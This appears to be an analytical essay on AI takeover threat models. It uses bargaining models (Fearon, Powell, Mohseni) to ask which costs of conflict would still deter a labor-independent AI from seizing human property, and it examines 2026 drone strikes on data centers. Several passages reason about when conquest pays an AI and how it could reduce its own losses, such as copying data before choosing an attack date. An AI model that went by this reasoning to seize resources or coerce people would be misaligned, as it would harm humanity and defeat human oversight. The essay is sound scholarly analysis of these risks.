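# Costs of conflict that remain for an AI that needs no human workers

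## Which costs of conflict depend on human workers, and which remain?

A cost of conflict is anything a party loses by fighting that it would have kept by settling. Political scientists use these costs to explain why most disputes between states never lead to war. In the last few years, philosophers and economists have applied the same reasoning to an advanced AI that has different goals from humans and is strong enough to defeat them. They ask whether such an AI would still lose enough by fighting to make a peaceful deal the better choice.

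Much of the cost of conflict for human conquerors has been lost labor. People's labor accounts for a large part of what a modern economy produces, so an army that kills workers, drives them off or turns them against it destroys much of the value of what it conquers. An AI with *labor independence*, meaning it can maintain and expand everything it relies on without human work, would not bear that cost. A *remaining cost* is a loss that such an AI would suffer from conflict with humans even if their labor were worth nothing to it.

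*Conquest* means taking by force what humans own or control, whether or not the humans survive. A *dominant AI* is an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, that would probably defeat humans in an open conflict. Saying that such an AI "prefers" something implies nothing about whether it has an inner life. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) uses the word only to summarize what AI systems reliably do.

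### Why fighting wastes something both sides could share

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives the standard account of why war is wasteful. In his example, two players are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth an average of $30 to each player, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Both players would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. These splits exist because a fight would destroy $40 that the players could otherwise have shared.

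The players don't need to be kind or equally strong to prefer a split to a fight. A player with a 90% chance of winning will hold out for at least $70, but the two can still find splits that both prefer to fighting.

A version in Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) suits the case of AI better because it measures the waste as a fraction of everything at stake. The total is set at 1, *p* is the chance that the AI wins a war, and *d* is the fraction of the total that the fighting destroys. The winner takes the remaining 1−*d*, so on average war gives the AI *p*(1−*d*) and humans (1−*p*)(1−*d*). These amounts are the disagreement points, which are what each side can expect if they reach no agreement.

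The AI will accept no peaceful share smaller than *p*(1−*d*), so humans can keep at most 1−*p*(1−*d*). Humans will accept no less than (1−*p*)(1−*d*). The divisions between those limits form the *bargaining range*, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. The width of the range is the human maximum minus the human minimum, which equals *d*, the damage that peace avoids, so there would be no range if fighting destroyed nothing.

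Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of winning, and a war would destroy 35% of the total, mostly through lost human labor. Then suppose machines do all the work, so the AI loses nothing when workers die or strike, and the war would destroy only 5%. Finally, suppose the AI is also certain to win. These numbers are illustrative.

| Case | *p* | *d* | AI's minimum | What humans can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
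| Human labor matters | 0.9 | 0.35 | 58.5% | 6.5% to 41.5% |
| Human labor is worthless | 0.9 | 0.05 | 85.5% | 9.5% to 14.5% |
| Human labor is worthless and the AI is certain to win | 1 | 0.05 | 95% | 0% to 5% |

The human maximum falls by almost two thirds when labor loses its value, although the AI is no stronger than before. The human minimum rises slightly because a human victory, however unlikely, would now leave more of the world intact for the winners. This rise helps humans little if the AI holds most of the advantages in the bargaining itself. The model sets the limits of a deal but doesn't determine where between them the deal will fall. A very patient or very fast negotiator could push humans down towards their minimum, which is zero when the AI is certain to win.

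Still, the human maximum can stay above zero even if humans are certain to lose. Branislav Slantchev (2014) points out in his lectures on the same model, *National Security Strategy*, that a side that is sure to lose keeps some bargaining power because it can inflict losses on the winner. He traces the idea to Paul Kecskemeti's 1958 study of surrender. In the table, this power is worth at most 5% of the total, which is the damage the AI would rather avoid.

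In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model only to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems, arguing that the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power widens, leaving the stronger side as little reason to bargain as people have with ants. He may well be right that the costs shrink, but a high *p* does not guarantee a low *d*. An invader that cannot lose may still find that the defenders have blown up the bridges it wanted to use. How far *d* would fall for a dominant AI depends on what could be destroyed and who could destroy it.

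The result also requires that the sides roughly agree on *p*, that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that what they are fighting over can be divided. Real wars still happen, mainly because sides misjudge each other's strength or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. A cost of conflict therefore gives an AI a reason to settle but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### How cheap labor makes property the prize

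When human labor loses its value, *d* falls, and what a conqueror would gain also changes.

A rich, well-armed country today usually has little to gain from conquering a weaker neighbor. Most of the neighbor's value comes from the work of its people, and the stronger country already benefits from that work by buying their products. Occupation would turn willing workers into resentful ones, who are hard to supervise and easy to provoke. The land and minerals alone would seldom be worth the trouble.

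If machines do every job that people do, wages fall towards the cost of running a machine that does the same work, because no employer will pay a person more than that. Land, energy and raw materials become relatively expensive because there are far more machines to use them. Humans end up living mainly on what they own. Property is much easier to steal than work, because workers can refuse to work for a conqueror, while a mine or solar farm produces as much for a thief as for its owner. The conqueror doesn't lose a trading partner either, since it can fill the conquered territory with copies of its own AI and continue trading.

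No longer needing human workers reduces what an AI loses by conquest and makes what it seizes more valuable to it. Conquest lets the AI use human property that it would have to pay for under peace.

By the economic principle of comparative advantage, even an AI that is better than people at everything could gain from leaving some tasks to them, because its own time has better uses. Mohseni accepts this but argues that people would be safe on that basis only if they added more to the AI's output than the resources they use up. Workhorses could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but the United States lost most of its horses and mules anyway. Noah Smith, an economics writer, defends the comparative-advantage view but acknowledges that if energy can be turned into computing power, it might be profitable to starve people in order to run more AI.

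The most developed case for optimism shows how much the costs of conflict usually depend on human labor. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare, wants zinc that humans produce, and is too strong for any government to punish. He finds three things that could still restrain it. If there are rival AIs, humans can move their production to whichever takes least. If there is only one AI, it has a stake in future human output, as a settled autocrat has in his subjects' taxes. And if the AI has only one chance to rob humans, they can limit production to what they need to live on until it pays them in advance.

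The autocrat's reasoning can be put in a formula. Let *S* be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, *T* what it gets each year by taxing, and *s* the smaller amount that it can take each year after a seizure has ruined people's reason to produce. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that it gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. Taxing is at least as good as seizing when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

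The left side is the future income that a seizure would destroy, and the right side is the immediate gain from seizing. A patient AI, with δ close to 1, will usually prefer to tax. But this argument works only because *s* is smaller than *S*, since robbed humans mine less zinc. An AI with labor independence could take the mines and work them itself. Its income would then have no reason to fall, so the left side would be zero and taxing would not be the better choice, however patient the AI was. The other two protections would also fail, because threats to move or withhold production would not deter an AI that can produce the same things without humans.

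Even where these protections hold, they protect people's lives better than their property or freedom. Thompson himself observes that a patient AI could keep humans as slaves, healthy and fed because sick slaves produce less.

Thompson suggests in a closing remark that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from humans. That holds for an AI that wants nothing humans have, but an AI that needs no human workers could still have a use for human land, power stations and ore.

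### How far AI is from labor independence

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined a population of AIs as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To pass this test, the AIs would need robots to repair power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and put up buildings to house the chips. The test is partly about deployment, because an AI with every necessary skill could still fail if people were running the power stations when they died. Mohseni treats independence as a matter of degree, scoring it from 0 to 1 by how much of its full output the AI could still produce without human cooperation.

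By this test, AI in late 2026 is still dependent, and close observers disagree sharply about how long that will last. Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in 2026 that output in every major sector of the economy would still fall to zero if people stopped working. She thought AI research was close to becoming the exception, but expected teams of AI agents working on it alone to get stuck within weeks. The Decoder reported in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it. Physical work lags further behind. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss humanoid robots, which factories already make by the thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, but which are not yet very useful. Cotra mainly blames their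 control software. Lee points to clumsy hands, poor energy efficiency and frequent repairs, and adds that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in its workers' heads. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty years, and allows a 10 to 20% chance that it never comes.

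Their disagreement affects when human labor stops offering protection, and perhaps whether it ever does. It matters somewhat less for whether an AI could take control before then. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly seize and hold power while people still did key physical jobs for them, some of them perhaps under coercion.

### The costs that remain

Take human labor out of the account, and five possible costs of attacking humans are left.

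- Fighting could destroy infrastructure and data that the AI needs or would like to have.
- The AI might lose the war, or win it and suffer sabotage afterwards.
- Rival AIs or coalitions of humans might come to the victims' defense.
- Later bargaining partners who learned how the AI had treated humans might trust it less and offer it worse terms.
- The AI would lose whatever humans are worth as a hedge, meaning as insurance against events that it cannot foresee.

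In the bargaining model, wrecked infrastructure and sabotage after a victory add to *d*, while the risk of defeat lowers *p*. Resistance by rivals could lower *p* and add to *d*, because it might change the outcome of the war and would probably make the war more destructive.

The AI could suffer damage to its standing and the loss of a hedge even after a quick victory that destroyed nothing. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive says that a bloodless seizure could still do harm, because once taking property by force becomes normal, every owner has to fear being next. These losses are easiest to treat as a separate amount *k*, also measured as a share of the total. The least that the AI would accept in peace then falls to *p*(1−*d*)−*k*, and the most that humans can keep rises by *k*. If the AI were certain to win, conflict would destroy 5% of the total, and *k* were 3%, humans could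 keep up to 8%.

Whether people could live as well on 8% as they do now depends on how rich the world has become. The percentages may also change. Fearon measures the costs of war against the value of what the sides are fighting over, so the same damage is a smaller percentage when the prize is larger. If sabotaging a power grid destroys 5% of everything at stake in a small economy, the same damage would be 0.005% in an economy a thousand times the size.

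## How large must the remaining costs be to protect humans?

An AI certain to win will concede at most the fraction of the total that it would lose by fighting. Whether people could live well on that fraction depends on how much they need. Most work on bargaining between humans and AI has skipped this question, because it compares peace only with war. Mohseni instead asks when an AI that gives no weight to human welfare would still leave people better off than they were before AI.

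### Mohseni's condition

In his model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x*, and the AI gets the rest. How much good the share does them depends on *s*, which here stands for the productivity of resources in human hands. It was 1 before AI, and it rises as AI technology gets more food from a field or more work from a kilowatt-hour. The human payoff is

*u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*sx*).

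This curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so the first few percent of the world's resources do people much more good than the last few.

Before AI, humans had everything (*x* = 1) at a productivity of 1, for a payoff of 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. The *baseline share*, *x*ₕ, is the share that would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. Setting the two payoffs equal gives

1 − e^(−*s*·*x*ₕ) = 1 − e^(−1), so *s*·*x*ₕ = 1 and *x*ₕ = 1/*s*.

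If AI makes resources 20 times as productive, people can live as well on 5% of the world's resources as they once did on all of them.

This answer depends on the assumption that better technology can fully make up for lost resources, not on the exponential curve. Any payoff that rises with the product *s*·*x* gives the same answer. In his robustness checks, Mohseni also tries a payoff in which technology doesn't help at all, and humans then need 63% of everything however productive the AI becomes. His main illustration sets *s* at 3, for a baseline share of one third, so a baseline share of 5% is fairly optimistic by the standards of his paper, although his checks go as high as *s* = 100.

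The AI's capability, κ, is how much it achieves towards its goal per unit of resources. Its independence, θ, measures how much it could still produce alone, on a scale from 0 to 1, so labor independence means θ = 1. Its cost of conflict, γ, is the output it would lose if bargaining broke down, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources at full productivity. γ combines the chance of defeat, the destruction *d* and the separate losses *k* from Powell's model.

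If the AI makes a deal that keeps humans cooperating, it gets κ(1 − *x*). If bargaining fails, it gets κ(θ − γ). It prefers the deal when 1 − *x* is larger than θ − γ, or

*x* < (1 − θ) + γ.

The right-hand side is the most that humans can obtain. To end up better off than before AI, they need more than *x*ₕ. An AI that doesn't care about them will therefore accept such a deal only if

(1 − θ) + γ > *x*ₕ.

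Such an AI will pay humans for what they supply, which is worth 1 − θ to it, and for not doing damage, which is worth γ. If the sum is less than people need, they can't make up the difference by negotiating better.

Suppose people need 5%, the AI is 96% independent, and it would lose 2% in a conflict. Human leverage is then 4% + 2% = 6%, which is just enough. (The example assumes that the human share is also large enough to keep people working, as it must be whenever the AI is not fully independent.) Once the AI automates the last 4%, leverage drops to 2%, and the AI would accept no deal that keeps people at their old standard of living.

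At full independence, humans keep their pre-AI standard of living only if γ > *x*ₕ, meaning that the AI would lose a larger share of its output in a conflict than the share of resources humans need. Mohseni doesn't count this as a mutually beneficial relationship, because the AI would do better if there were no humans, so it is closer to deterrence. He sets γ to zero in the rest of his paper, so he shows how large the remaining costs would have to be but doesn't estimate their actual size.

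### What happens to a cost as the AI grows

The condition still depends on capability, though no longer explicitly, because γ is a fraction of the AI's output. If humans could destroy at most 0.2 units of output, that would be 20% of everything the AI could produce when κ = 1, but only 2% when κ = 10.

| Case | κ | *s* | Share humans need | AI's cost of conflict | Can a deal keep humans above their pre-AI level? |
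|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 20 | 5% | 20% | Yes |
| AI grows, damage stays at 0.2 | 10 | 20 | 5% | 2% | No |
| AI grows, damage stays at 0.2, human productivity grows equally fast | 10 | 200 | 0.5% | 2% | Yes |
| AI grows, damage grows equally fast | 10 | 20 | 5% | 20% | Yes |

In the second row, the AI could do ten times as much as in the first with the 5% that humans occupy, while humans' needs and the damage they can threaten are the same. In general, if the damage is *L*, protection lasts only while *L* is larger than κ·*x*ₕ, which is what the AI could produce with the resources that humans need. With these numbers, protection ends at κ = 4. People who see this coming have a reason to halt the AI's growth while they still can, which creates other dangers.

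Humans are protected again in the third row. Since *x*ₕ = 1/*s*, the condition is equivalent to *s*·*L* > κ, so the *L* required does not change if *s* and κ both grow tenfold.

We can therefore test every cost of conflict by asking whether it grows with what the AI has. A *fixed cost*, such as the loss of one particular power station, stays the same size, so it matters less and less as the AI grows. A 1% chance of losing everything is a *scaling cost*, because the AI has more to lose as it grows. Mohseni applies much the same test to laws and institutions. In his model, they protect humans from an uncaring, independent AI only while the penalties they impose remain large relative to what the AI can produce.

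Many costs will probably fall in between. If the damage grows in proportion to κ^*a* and human productivity in proportion to κ^*b*, then protection that is adequate at the start will last if *a* + *b* is at least 1. So if the AI becomes 100 times as capable, humans stay protected if the damage and human productivity each grow tenfold.

Expanding into new territory, for example in space, doesn't by itself weaken the protection that a fixed cost gives humans, but finding better uses for the land that people live on does. Suppose that an AI comes to control a thousand times as many resources while κ, its output per unit of resources, stays the same. The fixed loss of 0.2 then shrinks from 20% of its output to 0.02%. The share of resources that humans need also shrinks, from 5% to 0.005%, so the loss is still four times as large as it has to be to protect them.

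In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers an extreme case of this kind of expansion, in which an AI encloses the Sun to capture all its light. To leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, the AI would have to give up about one part in 2.2 billion of that light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, a request he says Arnault would refuse.

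The comparison with Arnault holds for an AI that has nothing to lose by refusing, since it has no reason to grant a request just because the request is small. But if refusing would cost Arnault $100, he would do better to pay the $77 he was asked for. By the same logic, humans would need to threaten only one part in 2.2 billion of the AI's output. However, people confined to one planet might be unable to do even that much harm to an AI spread across the solar system, and the AI might not believe their threat.

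Human needs may also stop shrinking. Yudkowsky estimates that a human body runs on 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for everyone alive. Mohseni argues more generally that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only so far. If *s* levels off while κ keeps rising, any fixed cost eventually becomes too small to protect humans.

### How a peaceful deal can leave humans worse off

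Even when γ is larger than the baseline share, humans might not get that much, because the AI may bargain them down.

Mohseni models the bargaining with a standard formula based on John Nash's work. Each side's gain is how far the deal improves on its disagreement point. The two sides settle on the division that maximizes the product of their gains, with extra weight for the side with more bargaining power. Bargaining power here means advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position.

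If the talks failed, humans could end up worse off than before AI, because the AI could take some of what they own in a war or outbid them for land and energy. Suppose that failure would halve people's pre-AI payoff, and that the other numbers are those in the first row of the table. Humans will then accept anything above 1.9% of resources, and the AI will concede anything up to 20%. People need 5% to be as well off as they were before AI, but many of the shares in that range are smaller. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the formula gives humans about 8%. If the AI has nine tenths of the bargaining power, they get about 3.5%, and their payoff is 0.50, about a fifth less than the 0.63 they had before AI, even though both sides prefer this deal to conflict.

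As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people without labor to sell end up with no more than they would have had if the talks had failed. Bargaining power also made a large difference when Mohseni set γ to zero and ran the model on more than 16,000 combinations of randomly drawn values. A deal that would benefit both sides was possible in 62% of them, but an AI that gave no weight to human welfare made one in only 37%. He warns against reading these figures as probabilities, since they depend on the ranges he chose for the values.

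The same issue came up in the comments on Matthew Barnett's essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), which proposes giving AIs legal rights so that they have less reason to rebel. A critic argued that the "negotiated solution" between humans and much stronger AIs would really be extortion. As war became less risky for the AIs, he wrote, their best offer would eventually be a painless death for humans who didn't resist. Barnett replied that even extortion probably wouldn't leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would make the economy so much richer. He expected that people could secure something like a comfortable retirement.

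The model partly supports Barnett. If the AI's bargaining power stays at nine tenths and human productivity rises tenfold, people need only 0.5%. If conflict would still cost the AI 20% of its output, humans get about 1%, twice what they need. But if the AI's capability has also risen tenfold and the damage is a fixed cost, γ falls to 2% and humans get about 0.35%. Their payoff is then 0.50, the same as before the growth. In this example, growth makes people better off only if the cost of conflict grows too.

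These shares cover only resources, and people may also care about being in charge. In an extension of the model, Mohseni supposes that humans value their ability to correct the AI and that no gain in consumption would make up for losing it completely. An AI with almost all the bargaining power and no concern for human welfare then never leaves people above their pre-AI level of welfare, however many goods it gives them, because every correction threatens its goal. He leaves out conflict costs here as well, so a large enough γ might change the result. Still, conflict costs large enough to secure people a comfortable living may not be large enough to keep them in charge.

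### If there is more than one AI

Mohseni mostly treats the AI as a single party. Goldstein argues that the bargaining model applies equally to one powerful agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a union of different ones, because the structure of the game matters more than the makeup of the players.

If several AIs competed to work with humans, they would bid up the human share, but Mohseni finds that they would bid no higher than 1 − θ, the value of what humans contribute. When AIs are fully independent of humans (θ = 1), that value is zero, no matter how many AIs compete.

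Competition could change γ more. Suppose ten equally large AIs share the world, and one of them could seize human property in a war that would damage all ten equally. The attacker would gain all the seized property but bear only a tenth of the damage, so the damage would deter it much less than it would deter a single AI that owned everything. The other nine would suffer most of the damage and gain nothing, so they would have a reason to stop the attack.

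They might also punish it, which Mohseni models separately. Some AIs in a population leave humans a share of their resources, others leave nothing, and each type spreads in proportion to what it keeps. The selfish type spreads unless its expected punishment exceeds the share the generous type gives away. If generous AIs leave humans 5%, and monitors catch a selfish AI 20% of the time and take 30% of its resources, the expected loss is 6% and the selfish type does not spread. This punishment is a scaling cost, since it takes a fraction of whatever the AI has. But it is fragile if the monitors come from the same population. In this example, once more than one in six of the AIs are selfish, too few honest monitors remain and the selfish type takes over.

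Humans don't bargain as a single party. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Groups might find it just as hard to act together when they threaten the AI. A government that could wreck the AI's data centers might use that power to bargain only for its own citizens, or only for its leaders.

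### How much the AI wants the last few percent

The condition γ > *x*ₕ depends on the assumption that an AI that gives up 5% of its resources loses 5% of its output. This is true only if the last few percent of its resources are as useful to it as the first few, and for many goals they wouldn't be.

A goal is *insatiable* if more resources would always help to achieve it. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that almost any powerful AI would have such a goal. If an AI has many preferences, a single one that it can't fully satisfy is enough to give it a use for every remaining resource. Even an AI that only wanted to paint a particular car red could spend extra energy on making sure the car was red and on building defenses against anyone who might paint it blue.

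There is a good argument that an AI would always want a little more of the world's resources, but whether conflict is worth its cost depends on how much the AI would gain. If an AI wants to protect a red car, the billionth guard adds almost nothing. Suppose that an AI's payoff from a share *r* of all resources is proportional to 1 − e^(−10*r*). It always gains from having more, but leaving humans 5% would lower its payoff by only about 0.003%, so a conflict cost slightly above that would be enough to protect them. If the AI's payoff instead rises in a straight line, perhaps because it wants as many copies of something as possible, the cost would have to exceed 5%.

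Mohseni's own premise of insatiable goals goes further. He supposes that as the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to humans. He uses this premise mainly to work out how much an AI would have to care about people once they have no leverage, and he accepts that the premise may be false.

AIs may not want resources this badly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that even if power is useful for almost any goal, some agents may not pursue it, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests that some unintended preferences could take very little to satisfy. For example, an AI might want only a high score from whatever grades its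 work. But the proposal to satisfy these preferences is for AIs that can't yet overpower their developers. Redwood Research still sees a high risk that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would take control, even if their unintended preferences took little to satisfy.

An AI with modest wants could also have a different reason to attack. The If Anyone Builds It site notes that humans left alone might build a rival superintelligence. The AI would then expect to lose something by keeping the peace, which reduces the share that humans can keep. If conflict would cost the AI 8% of its output and leaving humans free would cost it 4% in expected losses to future rivals, people could keep at most 4%, which is less than the 5% they need.

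### Whether conflict costs really shrink

Mohseni says he has assumed, but not shown, that the relative cost of conflict falls. Goldstein's comparison with ants is an illustration, and the critic who commented on Barnett's essay only predicts that the costs of war will fall for AIs.

The assumption is plausible for damage that humans do directly, because humans have a limited number of bombs and a more productive AI can rebuild faster. It is much less obvious for losses that are percentages, such as a chance of total defeat or worse terms on every future trade. For those, γ shrinks only if the percentage falls, and an AI can become richer without that happening.

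When both sides invest more in a conflict, the increase may favor the attacker while spending is low and the defender once spending is high. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, from the research organization GovAI, finds this pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. If an AI tried to invade, humans would be the defenders, and heavy investment might make their territory harder to take. If humans tried to sabotage the AI's computers, they would be the attackers, and an AI that had found and fixed most of its own software flaws might lose very little.

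## What would fighting destroy that the AI needs?

An AI that attacked humans could lose equipment it already owns, property it hoped to take from them, and data that nobody could recreate. All three losses add to *d*, the share of the total that fighting destroys, but they don't deter an attack equally well.

Suppose an AI that is certain to win owns 90% of everything of value, and humans own the remaining 10%. Let *a* be the fraction of its own equipment that the AI would lose in a war, and *h* the fraction of human property that would be in ruins by the time the AI took it. By attacking, the AI gains 0.1(1 − *h*) and loses 0.9*a*, so the attack pays if

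0.1(1 − *h*) > 0.9*a*.

Suppose the AI owns 90% of all property and people own the other 10%. If the AI takes their property and they wreck 80% of it but can't reach the AI's, the AI still gains 2% of the total. If they also wreck 3% of the AI's equipment, it loses 2.7% of the total, more than it gains, so it would do better to leave them alone. Wrecking 1% of the AI's equipment hurts it as much as wrecking 9% of their own property.

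People who can destroy only what they own cannot make an attack worse for the AI than doing nothing, but they can still bargain. If they own 10% and an attack would bring the AI only 2%, they could offer it slightly more than 2% in exchange for peace and keep almost 8%.

### The machines an AI depends on

AI models run on specialized chips in data centers. The chips need uninterrupted electricity, cooling, and network connections to one another and to the outside world. They also wear out, so to keep running in the long term, an AI needs factories that make replacements, and those factories need machines, chemicals, clean water and power.

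Data centers and power stations are numerous, but some of the equipment they depend on comes from very few suppliers or takes years to replace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan. It prints the finest patterns on them with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier. ASML depends on the German firm Zeiss for the machines' mirrors. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and took more than three years to reach volume production there. Large power transformers are also slow to replace, because manufacturers build them to order and buyers have often waited two years or more.

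These times are for an economy that people run. Part of the wait for a transformer is due to other customers' earlier orders, and part of the time needed to open a chip plant is spent getting permits and training workers. An AI with labor independence would avoid some of these delays, but it would first have to build or take over a working version of every stage of the supply chain. It would probably be most vulnerable just after it had done so, when it might have only one or two automated plants making some essential component.

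The AI could partly choose whether its industry stayed that concentrated. Economies of scale favor a few large factories, while the danger of attack favors many smaller ones in different places. An AI that expected a war could build duplicates in advance. That would reduce the damage, but building them would use resources to prepare for fighting.

### What drone strikes did to data centers in 2026

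In March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes on Iran. This was the first time military action had disrupted a major US technology company's data center, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News. Drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly, and one that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes company statements in which Amazon described damaged buildings, interrupted power, and water damage from putting out the fires.

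AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centers or groups of them. If a fire or power cut disables one zone, the others are meant to take over. This works as long as the zones fail one at a time. According to the research firm TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once and impaired one in Bahrain, so customers' standard disaster recovery plans failed.

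A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline, as Markovic reports. Cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site later in the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one particular UAE zone. It was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

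Most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to an Amazon statement that Haranas (2026) quotes in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Amazon as a whole seems to have lost little. Haranas reports that AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, its highest rate ever, and that Amazon planned $220 billion of capital spending for the year.

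Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, had far fewer sites to fall back on when Ukraine attacked it in October. Drones struck three of its six data centers within a week. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, dates the first strike, at Sasovo, to the night of October 7–8. The second hit Kaluga on October 9, and the third hit Vladimir that weekend. Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, and Kaluga lost several modules.

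Yandex moved work to its surviving data centers after the first strike, but after it lost two more, the remaining ones could not handle all the work. By October 12, people across Russia were having trouble with Yandex's taxi, payment and email services. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) also describes problems at an airport, on news websites and with services that people with diabetes use to monitor their glucose. Customers in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis or food.

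A month later, Yandex said it had restored 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud and permanently lost the other 2.84%. It did not explain how it had calculated these percentages, according to EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026). The missing data could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Users of its consumer file-storage service could again reach 99.99% of their files by December 2, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

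Replacing the equipment is taking longer than recovering the data. Meduza cites expert estimates that Yandex would need about six months to replace what the drones had damaged, and the company withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. The strikes did not damage the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train its AI models, but the company moved them to safer sites. They were still not running on October 26, about two weeks after the last strike, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

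Amazon and Yandex each lost three facilities in the first round of strikes. These were a tiny part of Amazon's worldwide network but half of Yandex's. The fraction of sites an attacker can reach therefore seems to matter much more than the number. An AI with thousands of data centers on several continents would be in Amazon's position, and an AI that had just become independent might be in Yandex's.

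Neither case is a close model of a war between humans and an AI. Amazon's customers could move to regions that nobody was bombing, and a worldwide war might leave none. But repairs probably take less time than the long outage in Bahrain suggests, because a company has little reason to rebuild quickly where missiles are still landing. Data centers may also become harder to hit. Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE is considering building them underground.

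### Which data an AI could lose for good

An AI model is mostly its weights, the numbers set by training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary drive. The 100,000 terabytes that Yandex's customers may have lost could have held 50,000 copies of it. A finished model's weights don't change, so an old copy stored far away is as good as a new one. Destroying every copy of a widely distributed model would be nearly impossible.

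Records that change constantly are harder to protect. A signal takes about a hundredth of a second to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back. A busy database that waited that long at every change would run much more slowly, so cloud companies keep their up-to-the-second copies close together. The zones of an AWS region lie within about 100 kilometers of one another, so one war could damage them all. Copies farther away are usually older, and if the nearby ones are destroyed, any changes made since the last distant copy are lost.

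If a training run saves its state to a distant site every hour, an attack destroys at most an hour of work. The AI would still have to find other chips to continue the run, which could take far longer than redoing the lost hour.

Lee's point about production knowledge in workers' heads applies to today's chip factories, but an AI that could do without those workers would already have their knowledge in a form it could copy. Still, some of what makes a factory productive is the fine-tuning of particular machines, and those settings are of little use once the machines are destroyed. New machines need new tuning, even if the AI has a perfect record of how it tuned the old ones.

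Some human records are irreplaceable. Nobody can now measure the weather of 1950, or repeat a medical study that followed the same people for fifty years. How much an AI would lose if fighting destroyed these records depends on its goals, and it could avoid most of the loss by copying them first.

Amazon's and Yandex's customers lost data because they had no copy outside the drones' range and didn't know when the attack would come. An AI that starts a war can choose the date and make its copies beforehand. Data is therefore probably the weakest deterrent of the three, except for records that humans have kept out of the AI's reach.

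### What a delay costs

Equipment is different, because the AI can't keep a spare power station on a drive. It can rebuild, however, so what it loses is mainly time. Suppose the AI's capital, meaning all its chips, robots, factories and power plants, doubles every year. If a war destroys half of it, the AI is back where it was one year earlier. In general, losing a fraction *f* sets it back by

log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)) years.

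Losing 90% leaves a tenth, and a tenth needs about 3.3 doublings to grow back. Even losing 99% costs only 6.6 years.

How bad that is depends on δ, the weight that the AI gives to next year's gains. If everything the AI hopes to achieve arrives *n* years late, it loses at most a fraction 1 − δ^*n* of the value. (The true loss is somewhat smaller, because the AI also achieves something while it is rebuilding.)

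| Capital destroyed | Delay | Greatest loss if δ = 0.99 | Greatest loss if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 1% | 10% |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 3.3% | 30% |
| 99% | 6.6 years | 6.5% | 50% |

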